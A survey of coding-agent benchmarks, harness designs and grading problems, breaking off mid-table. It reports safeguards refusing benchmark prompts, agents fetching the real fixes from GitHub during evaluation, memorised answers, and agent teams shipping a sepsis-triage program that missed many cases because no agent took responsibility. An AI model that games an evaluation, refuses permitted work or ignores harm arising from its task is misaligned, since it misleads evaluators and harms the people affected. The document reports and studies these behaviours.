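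According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, Claude Fable 5 had a fallback rate of 100% on ProgramBench. Anthropic's safeguards refused some of the prompts that evaluators sent to Fable 5 and passed others to the less capable Opus 4.8, so a ProgramBench score under Fable 5's name doesn't measure Fable 5. The task instructions, reproduced in *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents* (2026), may have triggered the safeguards by calling the benchmark "reverse-engineering".

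Vetto, a company that builds similar tasks, audited the benchmark and found duplicated tests and problems with the environments and with fairness. Vetto's *ProgramBench Vetted* is a set of 50 new tasks intended to avoid these problems. Duplicated tests distort the share of tests passed because they count one behaviour several times. They have less effect on the resolve rate, since a program must pass every test to count as resolved.

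### What takes the place of a failing test

In repair, a failing test shows the agent a specific error, and the older tests check that the rest of the program still works. When the agent starts a new program, every test fails, so no single failure shows where to begin. The agent must also decide what the correct output is. If it works this out from the documentation, its tests will repeat any misreading.

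Comparing the agent's program with a reference program avoids this problem. Suppose an agent is rebuilding `wc`, the Unix tool that counts lines, and its test file has two lines of text but no line break after the second. The agent might expect the answer 2, then write a program that prints 2 and a test that confirms it. The real `wc -l` prints 1 because it counts line breaks. Running both programs on the same file exposes the error that the agent's test missed.

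Vetto describes the resulting loop, in which the agent tries an input on the reference program, forms a hypothesis about the rule behind the output, writes code to implement it, compares its program with the reference and revises. Harnesses such as those in *HarnessPro* (2026) and *GitSwarm* (2026) now build this loop into their instructions.

Comparison only helps with inputs that the agent thinks to try. In the first ProgramBench experiments, four of the leading models spent between 23% and 34% of their actions on the reference program. The Claude models kept returning to it as they wrote, while GPT-5.4 took almost all of its actions, of every kind, within the first 30 steps. An agent that studies the reference program only before writing can learn its rules but will miss the places where its own program breaks them. The only models that passed 95% of the tests on any task were three Claude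 models, which fits this explanation, though they differ from GPT-5.4 in many other ways.

Visible example tests are another substitute. Epoch AI's *MirrorCode*, developed with the evaluation group METR, also asks agents to rebuild programs that they can run but not read, and it gives them example tests and a tool that runs their program against those tests. About a third of the tests stay hidden, so an agent can't pass by storing the expected answers in a table.

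Opus 4.7 did far better in this setting. It rebuilt gotree, a biology toolkit with about 16,000 lines of code and more than 40 commands, in 14 hours for $251. Epoch AI estimates that a person without AI would need two to 17 weeks. The best versions of gotree passed 2,000 of the 2,001 tests, so the task still did not count as solved. Opus 4.7 led the benchmark at launch with 56%, according to The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days*, but every model failed the most complex tasks. Import AI (2026) quotes an estimate by the benchmark's creators that the leading models of a year earlier would have scored about 30%.

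The same model had resolved nothing on ProgramBench, at an average cost of $3.81 per task. Program size doesn't explain the difference, since gotree is nearly twice as long as ProgramBench's median original. A larger budget probably helped, but on ProgramBench Opus 4.7 stopped long before its limit. Failing visible tests give an agent a reason to continue, because they show that the program is still wrong. The two benchmarks use different programs and harnesses, so this comparison can't establish how much the tests contributed. Memorisation of the original code may have affected the results on both, but Epoch AI found that models rebuilt several programs they showed no sign of having memorised and failed on others that they had memorised.

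*ViBench 2.0* (Catasta, 2026) tests the more common situation, in which new software has no original to compare with. The benchmark comes from Replit, whose customers build software by describing what they want. Agents build 17 web products through a total of 241 feature requests. A separate agent then operates each finished product in a browser, as a user might, and works through a list of test plans.

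The three strongest models passed up to 98% of the plans but produced a fully working product in at most 65% of attempts. Each product had an average of 32 plans, so a 98% pass rate would give about 52% fully working products if failures were random, and more if they clustered in a few products. Over three releases of one model family, the share of the public products that worked fully on the first attempt rose from 3% to 53%, while the cost of building one fell by more than half.

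## Roles, teams and harness parts: what each adds when the model is fixed

Building a whole product is a big job, so it seems natural to divide it among several agents, as a company does among its staff. Designers usually do this through the profile module, giving the same model a different role in each agent's prompt. They can instead keep one agent and add parts to its harness, such as file tools, a task list or a way of shortening the history. Both approaches tend to use more tokens, and only experiments that hold the model fixed can show what each adds.

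### From a role prompt to a team

*ChatDev* (Qian, Liu and colleagues, 2023) splits software development into five subtasks, from design to testing, and gives each one to a pair of agents with roles such as reviewer and programmer. One agent gives instructions and the other carries them out. They talk until they agree or reach ten rounds, and only their solution goes on to the next subtask.

All the agents ran on ChatGPT-3.5. The researchers scored the finished programs by multiplying three measures: the share with no placeholder code, the share that ran, and how closely the code matched the request in meaning. ChatDev scored 0.40. GPT-Engineer, a single agent that writes the program in one step, scored 0.14 and used a third as many tokens. Removing the role descriptions lowered ChatDev's score to 0.22, the lowest of any ChatDev version tested.

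The roles helped partly because they contained requirements. A programmer agent whose role included a preference for graphical interfaces built them, but wrote command-line programs without that role. A reviewer described as careful about bugs found more of them. The same instructions could go in a single agent's prompt. MetaGPT, the other multi-agent system in the comparison, used four times as many tokens as GPT-Engineer and scored only 0.15, so adding agents alone was not enough. None of the three metrics measures whether a program does what the user asked.

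*MetaGPT* (2023) replaces most of the conversation with documents and a fixed procedure. As *Improving the Efficiency of Language Agent Teams with Adaptive Task Graphs* (2026) describes it, a product manager writes the requirements, an architect turns them into a design, a project manager lists the tasks, an engineer writes the files, and a quality engineer tests and debugs them for up to five rounds. Each agent watches a shared message board and acts only on certain kinds of message.

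*AgentCoder* (2023) uses a smaller team with a clearer purpose: a programmer agent writes the code, a tester agent designs the tests, and a plain script runs them and returns any errors to the programmer. A separate tester is less likely to copy a mistake from the code, though both agents can still misread the same task description. *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* describes a stricter version for Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, in which the tester decides when to submit and the programmer never receives the test files.

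### Why teams fail

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan et al., 2025) examined more than 1,600 records of runs from seven multi-agent frameworks, including ChatDev and MetaGPT. The frameworks failed on 41% to 86.7% of their tasks. The paper identifies 14 kinds of failure in three groups: problems in the system's design, such as a vague specification or an unclear role; agents misunderstanding each other or working from different information; and poor checking. Agents assigned to verify the work often did so superficially.

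Two fixes to ChatDev raised its success by 9.4% and 15.6%, which suggests better design can prevent some of these failures. The taxonomy doesn't show how often a single agent would have failed on the same tasks, but Cemri and colleagues note that multi-agent systems often perform only minimally better than single agents on popular benchmarks. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) cites a later finding that single agents with the same tools and retrieved context often do as well or better, at much lower cost.

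Coordinating agents also introduces bugs. In *Understanding Issues, Causes and Solutions in Open-Source LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), problems with orchestration and execution, including endless loops and runs that stopped too early, were the largest group reported, at 22.0%. Problems with memory and sharing state between agents made up another 14.7%.

A team can also fail because nobody checks the finished program. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared a single agent with a team of one project manager and eight coders, all running the same Claude model. The manager divided the job into eight modules, one for each coder.

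One task was to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. No program could do both on the test set, because catching 95% of the cases meant treating at least 27 of the 100 patients at $4,000 each. Discharging the others cost $500 each, so the average would be at least $1,445. The experiment therefore mainly measured which goal the agents gave up, rather than how well they could program.

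With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the teams' programs than for the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.6, and at most five for the two weaker models. The second task was a news recommender that had to avoid misinformation but also attract views. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap on that task, at three points, and the other models had gaps of 12 to 17, so a small gap on one task does not guarantee a small gap on another.

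To find out why the teams did worse, the researchers had another model read the transcripts and record whether any agent had tested the complete program on real data, whether any had noticed the harm, and whether any had tried to fix it. On the sepsis task, teams running Mythos Preview did all three less often than the single agent. Across the five models, the single agents' advantage averaged 24 points, but it shrank to four once the researchers accounted for these three behaviours. Srinivasan and colleagues call the problem diffusion of responsibility. Each coder kept to its own module, which is reasonable for an agent following instructions, but no agent took responsibility for harm that arose in the whole system.

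This explanation is convincing for the sepsis task but weaker for the recommender, where the same behaviours consistently explained part of the gap only with Opus 4.7. The model that labelled the transcripts also had access to each sepsis program's score, which could have influenced its labels, although it had to support each label with a quotation.

Having agents review each other's modules did not reliably help, even when their instructions mentioned safety. A group chat helped some models on the sepsis task, but not consistently. Naming one coder as safety lead, with permission to edit any file, was more effective. The most reliable remedy was to combine a safety lead with a safety specification that the manager wrote before dividing the work. This combination brought the teams up to the single agent's level on the sepsis task and close to it on the recommender, except with Opus 4.6. The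 specification did not lead teams to test more often, and seems to have worked by making the coders more cautious. The experiments used only Claude models. They did not measure ordinary bugs, but a team that never runs the combined program will miss those too.

### Five ways to shorten the history

A single agent avoids these handovers, but everything it reads must fit in one context window. Fan and colleagues, whose task list came up earlier under planning, built a harness that let them vary the history policy, the task list and the tools separately. They ran four open models on SWE-bench Verified and on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 command-line tasks. For each model and benchmark, they tested five history policies at each of four window sizes, one version without the task list and one with only a shell, for a total of 176 settings.

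Every policy except "none" keeps the system prompt, the task and the most recent turns word for word, and shortens everything in between. The table shows the results on SWE-bench Verified for Nemotron-3 550B, the largest model in the study. Each cell gives the resolve rate and the average cost per task.

| Policy | What the harness does | 32,000-token window | 128,000-token window |
|---|---|---|---|
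| None | Ends the run when the window is full | 6.4%, $0.26 | 59.8%, $2.08 |
| Stubs | Replaces old tool output with a short note | 51.4%, $2.57 | 65.2%, $2.47 |
| Stubs with recall | Also saves the output so the agent can ask for it | 53.6%, $2.70 | 67.4%, $2.64 |
| Summary | Has the model condense older messages | 58.4%, $1.25 | 65.8%, $2.54 |
| Staged | Uses stubs with recall first, then a summary if needed | 55.6%, $1.45 | 65.8%, $2.33 |

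The staged policy starts inserting stubs when the history reaches 60% of the usable window and summarises only if the history still exceeds 85%. The other three act at 85%. If all of a 128,000-token window is usable, the staged policy begins at about 77,000 tokens and summarises at about 109,000.

Shortening the history helped most when the context window was small. Without it, an average of 78.7% of SWE-bench runs overflowed a 32,000-token window, most of them while the agent was still looking for the fault. Only 8.7% overflowed the largest window. The average advantage of the four shortening policies over no shortening fell from 35.7 percentage points at 32,000 tokens to 15.9 at 64,000, 5.5 at 96,000 and 2.7 at 128,000. The policies let runs continue for longer but otherwise changed the agents' behaviour very little.

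The choice among the four made little difference to success. The staged policy had the lowest average cost at every window size, though it wasn't the cheapest for every model, as the table shows. It saved money because stubs are free to make and often save enough space to avoid a summary, which needs another model call. Recall added little. In more than half of the settings that offered it, the agent never used it, presumably because it could open the file again. Stubs with recall did better than plain stubs in 15 of 32 comparisons and worse in 14.

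### Tools and task lists for different models

Fan and colleagues tested the other two parts with the staged policy and the largest window. The full harness has a shell, a task list, and separate tools for reading, writing, editing and searching files, and for fetching web pages. The table gives the resolve rate and cost per task on SWE-bench Verified.

| Model | Full harness | Shell in place of the other tools | No task list |
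|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3 30B | 25.2%, $0.09 | 10.2%, $0.03 | 13.6%, $0.02 |
| Nemotron-3 120B | 44.0%, $0.34 | 42.4%, $0.35 | 46.6%, $0.25 |
| Nemotron-3 550B | 65.8%, $2.33 | 69.4%, $1.11 | 67.8%, $3.31 |
| Mistral-Medium-3.5-128B | 68.6%, $3.14 | 45.4%, $1.72 | 69.0%, $4.65 |

Nemotron-3 550B solved more issues with the shell alone than with the full harness, at less than half the cost. It combined several operations in one command and made larger edits, so it needed fewer turns. With the full harness, Mistral did about as well as Nemotron-3 550B, but it lost 23.2 percentage points when it had only the shell. It never edited a file in a third of its shell-only runs, compared with 1.2% of runs with all the tools. A model's overall ability therefore doesn't predict which interface it needs. The difference more likely comes from training. Nemotron-3 30B, for example, kept calling file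 tools that the shell-only harness didn't have, and 66% of its shell-only runs on Terminal-Bench ended that way.

The type of task also matters. On Terminal-Bench, Mistral scored 43.8% with the shell alone and 37.1% with every tool, although with 89 tasks this difference could be chance. Even with every tool, it used the shell for 72% of its actions on Terminal-Bench, compared with 40% on SWE-bench.

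The task list nearly doubled the success rate of Nemotron-3 30B. Without the list, 68.6% of that model's runs ended before it had edited anything. For Nemotron-3 550B and Mistral, the list cut the cost by about 30% and made no clear difference to success. Most of the turns it saved were checks after the fix. In Yang and colleagues' study of agents that continue after their tests pass, this kind of work often changed nothing.

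The tools comparison changes several things at once. The file tools also require the agent to read a file before editing it, and they report syntax errors after each edit, so some of Mistral's gain may come from these checks. The researchers ran each setting only once. The large differences for Mistral and Nemotron-3 30B are much larger than chance would explain, and the 3.6-point gain for Nemotron-3 550B was statistically significant, but the smaller ones are not reliable.

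### Which parts help an agent write a whole program

In *Beyond the Model*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested harness parts on ProgramBench, where agents rebuild entire programs, whereas repairing an issue usually means changing a few lines. They started from mini-SWE-agent, which has a single shell tool, added one part at a time, and then combined all the parts in a harness called NanoHarness.

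| Added to mini-SWE-agent | Qwen3.7-Max | DeepSeek-V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (score) | 42.88 | 45.14 |
| Tools for reading, writing, editing and finding files | +4.57 | +3.54 |
| Subagents for specific checks | +5.91 | +4.46 |
| Subagents for general development roles | lower | lower |
| Task list | slightly higher | slightly higher |
| Skills, or written procedures loaded on request | higher | higher, by more |
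| History compression | −4.86 | −3.85 |
| All parts together | +7.37 | +6.21 |

The scores appear to be the average percentage of hidden tests passed, since even the much stronger Claude Fable 5.1 completes only 7% of the programs.

A subagent is a separate run that the main agent starts for one job. In NanoHarness, it begins with an empty history, has a restricted set of tools and returns a report, while the main agent controls the budget and the final submission. The general subagents, whose roles resembled those in ChatDev's imaginary company, covered requirements, architecture, coding, testing and repair, and they lowered the score. The specific subagents studied the original program's behaviour, compared its output with the new program's, and reviewed the submission. They gave the largest gain of any single part. Both kinds made more tool calls than mini-SWE-agent, so activity alone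 doesn't explain the difference. The useful subagents could check their results against the original program.

They also corrected the amount of probing, which means running the original program to see what it does. Without help, the agent sometimes probed too much or hardly at all. When rebuilding jq, a tool for processing data files, mini-SWE-agent probed 133 times, missed much of the main functionality and passed 25% of the tests, while NanoHarness probed 43 times and passed 68%. For calcurse, a calendar program, mini-SWE-agent probed three times and passed 62%, while NanoHarness probed 45 times and passed 75%. These are two chosen examples, but the distribution of probes across all the tasks shifted in the same direction.

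Compression lowered the scores even though it reduced input tokens by 54% for Qwen and 77% for DeepSeek. Hu and colleagues think it removed requirements and details that the agent needed later. The agents also took 41% and 62% fewer steps, so part of the loss may come from stopping too early. In Fan and colleagues' results, by contrast, shortening the history did little harm and often rescued a run. Their policies didn't shorten the history until it filled at least 60% of the usable window, and for most of them the threshold was 85%. NanoHarness immediately cuts any very large output to a short preview but doesn't start summarising until 350,000 tokens, so the previews hide information while there is still plenty of room.

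Combining the parts raised the score more than any single part did, but two of those parts had lowered it on their own. The obvious next test is a version without those two, which might score higher still. The tools result should also be interpreted cautiously, because Hu and colleagues changed how the model issues its calls when they added the tools.

### Swapping the whole harness

The same study compared mini-SWE-agent with OpenCode, a full open-source product, using ten models. On SWE-bench Pro, OpenCode's lead shrank from about six points with the weakest Qwen model to 2.7 with the strongest. DeepSeek's weakest model gained little from OpenCode, its middle models gained more, and its strongest solved 34.3% of tasks with OpenCode and 33.7% with mini-SWE-agent. On ProgramBench the pattern reversed, and only the newest models did consistently better with OpenCode. A weak model can benefit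 from help with a routine repair but may be unable to manage a complicated harness on a long, open-ended task.

Few published comparisons isolate the effect of the harness this clearly. Baltes and Treude (2026), in *Toward Evidence-Based Agentic Software Engineering*, used language models to annotate 325 experiments from 146 papers. The papers gave the exact version of every harness for only 15 experiments. Of the 226 experiments that compared harnesses, 35 had no comparison in which only the harness changed, and 115 had at least one in which the model changed too. Versions matter because these products change every week. They cite a test of 35 releases of Qwen Code with one model, in which tokens per task rose from about 391,000 to 668,000 with no gain in the resolve rate.

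Most comparisons also don't measure how much results vary when the same set-up is run again. Liu and Han (2026) measured this in *What Does a Harness Buy?*. They tested seven models in Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode on the 45 hardest tasks in SWE-bench Verified, and four of the models on the other 447. The agents had no internet access because, in early runs with web access, 71% of attempts by the DeepSeek and Qwen models fetched the real fix from GitHub.

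At the median, changing the harness altered the outcome of 13% of the hard tasks, the same share as running the same harness again. Changing the model altered 26%. No harness led across the seven models. On the larger set, Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differed by an average of 0.2 points, and the data rule out an average difference of more than two points. This is strong evidence that, for repair, an elaborate harness has no general advantage over a shell and a short prompt. Claude Opus 5.5 passed 36 or 37 of the 45 hard tasks in Claude Code, 37 in mini-SWE-agent and 38 in OpenCode. Claude Opus 5 stayed within one task of its usual result when the researchers removed Claude Code's editing tools, and again when they removed its shell.

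Some combinations of model and harness did differ. With Qwen3.8-27B, OpenCode trailed the other two harnesses by eight to nine points on the larger set. In 34 attempts, a response reached OpenCode's length limit and OpenCode did not prompt the model to continue. Of those attempts, 33 failed. Claude Code did prompt the model to continue, and lost only one attempt that way. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, OpenCode led mini-SWE-agent by 14 points on the hard tasks but by less than two on the rest. Testing only one of these models would therefore have given a misleading picture of the other.

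Comparing harnesses on a single run can be misleading, even with a large task set. In the first run of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the 447 tasks, all three harnesses scored within 0.2 points of each other. In the second, mini-SWE-agent was 3.4 points behind OpenCode, a gap that would have passed a significance test if that had been the only run. Liu and Han also point to a study in which one harness scored 19.1% with a minimal connection to the benchmark and 73.4% with a full one, so some reported harness effects are due to differences in set-up.

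Costs varied more between harnesses than success rates did. With GLM-5.3-Flash, Claude Code cost three to four times as much per task as OpenCode and passed 41 of 90 attempts to OpenCode's 36, a difference that could be due to chance. With Claude Opus 5.5, the three harnesses were within 8% of each other. Claude Code sends about 16,600 tokens of instructions and tool descriptions with every step, OpenCode 7,000 and mini-SWE-agent 800. But with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, mini-SWE-agent used the most tokens in total, because it took 141 steps to Claude Code's 104 and the history grows with each step.

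Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, report a far larger gap in token use. They ran two models on 50 terminal tasks in three harnesses, and success rates differed by at most eight points, but OpenCode used about 40 times as many tokens per solved task as Goose, another open-source agent. That figure is hard to believe because Goose's reported total with Qwen 3.6 Plus works out to only about 750 tokens per turn. An agent normally resends its whole history every turn, and mini-SWE-agent's opening instructions alone are longer than 750 tokens. Goose probably counts tokens differently, and Vats and Golev list token accounting among the likely causes.

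Their record of how the harnesses failed is more useful. With both models, Goose failed mostly by stopping when it was stuck, while OpenHands more often submitted a wrong solution or ran out of turns, and OpenCode more often ran out of time. Someone who has to review every patch might reasonably prefer a harness that stops when it is stuck to one that submits a wrong patch.

### Choosing parts for a given model

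For repair with a strong model, a shell and a short prompt are a good starting point. If the model was trained on one harness, that harness should be the first choice, since Liu and Han cite losses of up to 29 points when such models moved to another.

The designer should then read 20 or 30 failed trajectories before adding anything. If the model calls file tools that don't exist, or ends runs without an edit, that is a reason to supply those tools. A task list is worth trying when a weak model gives up early or a strong one keeps checking a finished fix. If runs overflow the context window, the staged policy is the natural choice, but it should start only when space is short. If responses break off in the middle, the designer should raise the length limit or prompt the model to continue, which is a much smaller change than a new harness.

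Building a program from scratch justifies a more elaborate harness, provided the model is strong enough to use it. The evidence is strongest for file tools and for subagents whose work can be checked. There is little evidence for a team of general roles. In Xu and colleagues' study of security patches, a multi-agent system went from 13 fixes to eight when the model changed, which gives no reason for confidence in such a team. If the work needs a team, one agent should be responsible for running the whole program and have permission to change any part of it.

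Each addition needs a trial with the model that will use it, alongside a repeat run without the addition. Cost per solved task is a poor measure of the result because it can favour a set-up that solves only the easy tasks. In Fan and colleagues' study, Mistral resolved 116 more of the 500 issues with all the tools than with the shell alone, for an extra $710, or about $6 each. Most teams would pay that to have a bug fixed, yet the shell alone looks better on cost per resolved issue, at $3.79 against $4.58.

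## Judging whether a patch is correct and what a score means

Most of the comparisons so far counted a task as solved when the patch passed the hidden tests. But tests cover only the cases someone wrote down, so a wrong patch can pass. Tests can also require details that weren't in the issue, which makes some correct patches fail. And an agent may pass only because it remembered the answer or looked it up.

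### A patch that passes and is still wrong

A plausible patch is correct only if it does what the issue requires and breaks nothing else. Suppose a function named `minutes` turns a duration such as `1h30m` into a number, and a user reports that it crashes on `2h`. The issue asks for the function to accept hours, minutes or both. An agent writes:

```
def minutes(text):
    hours, rest = text.split("h")
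    return int(hours) * 60 + int(rest[:-1] or 0)
```

The hidden tests check that `minutes("2h")` returns 120 and that `minutes("1h30m")` returns 90. Both pass, so the task counts as resolved, but `minutes("45m")` crashes because the text has no "h" to split at. The agent's code didn't handle this case and the tests happened not to cover it, so the patch passed without any cheating.

*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) describes a real task with this weakness. The task came from Flipt, a tool for switching software features on and off, and asked for a new cache layer to store results for later use. The hidden tests checked only how the new code handled errors, so a version in which `setJSON` stored nothing and `getJSON` always returned false would have passed.

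Estimates of how often wrong patches pass the tests vary with the method and the agent. *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) summarises two studies. One manually examined 251 patches from SWE-agent with GPT-4 and found that 12.75% were wrong but passed the tests. The other covered three systems on SWE-bench Verified and found that an average of 7.8% of the plausible patches were wrong.

### Added tests and the developers' fix

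The easiest way to check patches more strictly is to write more tests. A test for `45m` would have exposed the faulty patch above. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (Aggarwal and Hu, 2026) describes SWE-ABS, a system that automates this. It adds tests for code that the existing tests don't reach, then generates plausible but wrong patches and writes tests that reject them. Among patches from the top 30 submissions on Verified that had passed the original tests, the added tests rejected about 20%, and all 30 submissions changed rank. Some of the rejected patches may have been correct, because an added test can require behavior that the issue doesn't specify.

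Another check compares the patch with the developers' own fix. Researchers usually do this by hand on Defects4J, while the tool PatchDiff generates tests on which the two versions behave differently. PatchDiff could find the crash on `45m`. It could also report `1H30M` if the developers' version happened to accept capital letters, even though nobody had asked for that, so someone still has to decide which differences matter.

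### Asking a maintainer

A project's maintainers can judge whether they would accept a patch, including whether it is readable and fits the rest of the code. METR (2026) asked four maintainers from three SWE-bench Verified projects to review 296 patches by five models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. All but 31 had passed the hidden tests. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or a model had written each patch.

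The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the original human fixes, all of which the projects had merged, and accepted only 68%. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a model with 34% would get an adjusted score of 50%. The adjusted rate was still 24.2 percentage points below the pass rate on the hidden tests. Roughly half of the patches that passed the tests would not have been merged.

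Some of the rejected patches didn't solve the reported problem or broke other code, and the tests had missed the error. Others worked but were verbose or ignored the project's conventions. GPT-5 had more trouble with code quality than the Claude models did. An agent could fix many of these faults if the maintainer sent the patch back, as would happen with a human contributor, but the agents in this study had only one attempt. Newer models may also do better. METR found weak signs that the gap was widening over time, but these largely disappeared when it counted only models that were the best available when released.

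FrontierCode, a benchmark from Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, is designed to turn maintainers' standards into a repeatable grading process. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes 150 tasks from 36 open-source projects. More than 20 maintainers wrote the tasks, spending over 40 hours on each, and decided which faults would stop them from merging a patch. A patch with any such fault scores zero. Otherwise its score depends on a weighted list of criteria.

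Some of these criteria can be checked with ordinary software. The agent's own new tests must fail on the original code, to show that they detect the problem. Other checks limit which files a patch may change and how many lines it may add. A model grades readability and style. Another model can adapt the tests to the names the agent chose, so that a good patch isn't rejected over a function name, though it may adapt them too far.

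In one task, the agent had to create a function `LOG_WARNING()` and use it for every warning in a C++ project. Claude Opus 4.8 used it for the first line of a long warning but sent the remaining lines directly to the standard error stream. The output was what the maintainer wanted, but the patch failed because a later change to `LOG_WARNING()` could send the two parts of a warning to different places. The objection is reasonable, but another maintainer might have accepted the patch. In METR's study, 32% of human fixes that had already been merged failed a second review, so a strict pass or fail from one project's maintainers will always contain some personal judgement.

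Lu and colleagues report 81% fewer errors than SWE-Bench Pro. They describe this figure once as the reduction in wrong patches accepted and once as the reduction in all grading errors, so it is unclear which it measures. The tasks are private, which protects them from contamination but prevents outsiders from checking the figure.

### What a machine-checked proof covers

Unlike a test, which tries only particular inputs, a proof can cover every input of a given kind. In a machine-checked proof, a program called a proof checker verifies each logical step, so nobody has to trust the proof's author. Such proofs used to take too much work for most software. Verifying seL4, an operating-system kernel, took 20 person-years.

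Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries, in a project with the company Theorem. In some cases Claude first had to fix bugs it found. The proofs concern the compiled code, so they don't depend on the compiler translating the source correctly.

One kind of result shows that a test program built from a library for RISC-V processors cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. This is far stronger than passing many tests, but it applies only to single-threaded programs. It doesn't cover larger inputs, library code that the test program never calls, or whether the program's output is correct.

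The `minutes` function shows why this last limit matters. Nobody could prove that the agent's version never crashes on a valid duration, because it crashes on `45m`. If the agent changed it to return 0 in such cases, the proof would succeed, but the answer would still be wrong. Proving that the answer is right requires a formal definition of the right answer, which a vague issue doesn't supply. Such proofs are therefore best suited to security fixes, where preventing memory errors may be most of what the fix has to achieve.

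### Flawed tests in SWE-bench Verified and Pro

Published scores still rely almost entirely on hidden tests, so the quality of those tests matters a great deal. In February 2026, OpenAI reported an audit of 138 tasks in SWE-bench Verified that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of the tasks:

- In 35.5%, the tests required a particular implementation. One test file imported a function named `get_annotation`, which the issue never mentioned, so a correct fix with any other name failed.
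- In 18.8%, the tests checked behaviour that the issue did not describe. The developers' fix for one SymPy task had resolved three issues at once. The agent saw only one of them, but the tests covered all three.
- The other 5.1% had various other problems.

The 59.4% covers only tasks that OpenAI chose because a model had failed them. It amounts to 82 tasks, or 16.4% of the 500 in the whole benchmark. That is still more than Epoch AI's earlier estimate of 5–10%, which was based partly on the fact that maintainers had merged all the original fixes. A merged fix is probably good, but its tests can still wrongly reject a different fix.

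If no agent could pass the 82 flawed tasks, the highest possible score would be 83.6%. By September 2026 the best score had reached 97%, or 485 tasks, which requires passing at least 67 of the flawed tasks. Good guesses about the projects' conventions could explain some of those passes. Otherwise the agents must have already had, or found, details that the issues didn't contain.

SWE-bench Pro has similar problems, even though its tasks include lists of requirements. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, from July 2026, an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as suspicious. Agents then investigated each flagged task with access to the code, and a researcher made the final decision. Separately, five engineers reviewed each task. Both reviews also found tests that were too weak. The engineers judged this to be the main problem for 9.4% of the benchmark,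 compared with 4.1% in the agent-assisted review.

Aggarwal and Hu looked only for tests that are too strict. They asked two models to imagine competent developers who had read the task but not the tests, and to judge whether every correct fix those developers might write would pass. They flagged a task only if both models judged that a correct fix could fail. On tasks where the answer was already known, this method caught 100 of the 112 with overly strict tests and wrongly flagged four of the 94 others. Those 94 were easy tasks that at least 90% of the top submissions had solved, so the method may make more mistakes on harder ones.

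Dan and colleagues revised the public tasks. Engineers spent 404 hours checking 200 tasks that automated audits had flagged, and a final review covered the whole set. The team removed 89 tasks and repaired 391.

| Review of the 731 public tasks | What it counted | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, agents with a researcher | Broken tasks | 200 (27.4%) |
| OpenAI, five engineers per task | Broken tasks | 249 (34.1%) |
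| Aggarwal and Hu | Tests stricter than the specification | 258 (35%) |
| Dan and colleagues | Tasks repaired or removed for any reason | 480 (66%) |

For 223 of the repaired tasks, the main change was to the grading files, for example to stop a script from running every test in the project. The 66% is therefore not the share of tasks that gave wrong results. Scores can also exceed 70% despite OpenAI's estimate of 30%, and leading models had already reached 80.3%, because weak tests make a task easier to pass.

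When a test is too strict, one can loosen it or add the missing requirement to the instructions. Dan and colleagues changed the instructions. In one task, the tests required an application's name to appear as `Sample`, but an agent that followed the original instructions would have reported `Sample.app`, so they added that the ending must be removed. A second engineer, who had not seen the original fix, then had to write a passing solution from the revised instructions alone. Of the 27 tasks with revised instructions, 18 had been solved by no agent tested on the old version, and 15 are now solved by all the frontier systems. The drawback is that the agent receives more guidance than it would from a real issue.

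Aggarwal and Hu instead had a model loosen the tests on Verified. They then regraded 2,186 patches that had failed the strict tests, all from the top 30 submissions, and 61% passed. Counting these as resolved would raise a submission's score by up to 12 percentage points. But loosening any test lets some wrong patches through. When they forced the model to loosen tests that neither judge had flagged, 29% of the failed patches passed, so some of the 61% are probably wrong.

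METR's maintainers reviewed patches that had failed the hidden tests for 27 issues and found an acceptable patch for only one issue. With so few issues, the true rate could be several times higher. They also applied a stricter standard, since they could reject a working patch for its style.

Errors in both directions affect a score differently as it rises. If *s* is the reported resolve rate, *w* the share of passing patches that are wrong, and *v* the share of failing patches that are correct, then

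actual rate = *s*(1 − *w*) + (1 − *s*)*v*

Suppose 8% of passing patches are wrong (*w*) and 30% of failing patches are correct (*v*). A reported score of 80% then corresponds to an actual rate of 79.6%. The errors almost cancel out, although the tests give the wrong result on more than 12% of the tasks. A reported 95% corresponds to only 88.9%, because there are many passes that may be wrong and few failures that may be correct. In practice *w* and *v* will change with the agent, but a very high score can overstate the actual rate by more than it can understate it.

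### Answers from memory and from the web

OpenAI checked for contamination by using GPT-5 to prompt three other models about the tasks in Verified, with up to 15 turns to elicit memorized details. Claude Opus 4.5 reproduced, word for word, a comment from the code that a fix had removed. Gemini 3 Flash reproduced the new pattern for valid usernames in a Django fix when given little more than the task's identifier. GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, its written reasoning mentioned that a parameter named `edit_only` had appeared around Django 4.1. The tests required that parameter, but the issue didn't specify it.

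Some issues also contain the solution. In the manual study of 251 SWE-agent patches, the issue included the complete solution in 32.67% of cases. An agent can copy such a solution even if the task wasn't in its model's training data, so the model's training cutoff date doesn't help detect this problem.

Leading questions can draw out a model's memory of a project, but they don't show how much that memory helps in an ordinary run. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, measured this more directly by disguising the projects. They reworded the issues, renamed files, classes and functions, reordered definitions, and rewrote code near the fault without changing its behavior. Django's `QuerySet`, for example, might become `LedgerSuite`. Software translated the agent's commands and patches back to the real names, so the original tests could still grade the result.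 All four models ran in mini-SWE-agent.

| Model | Original project | Only names changed | Full disguise |
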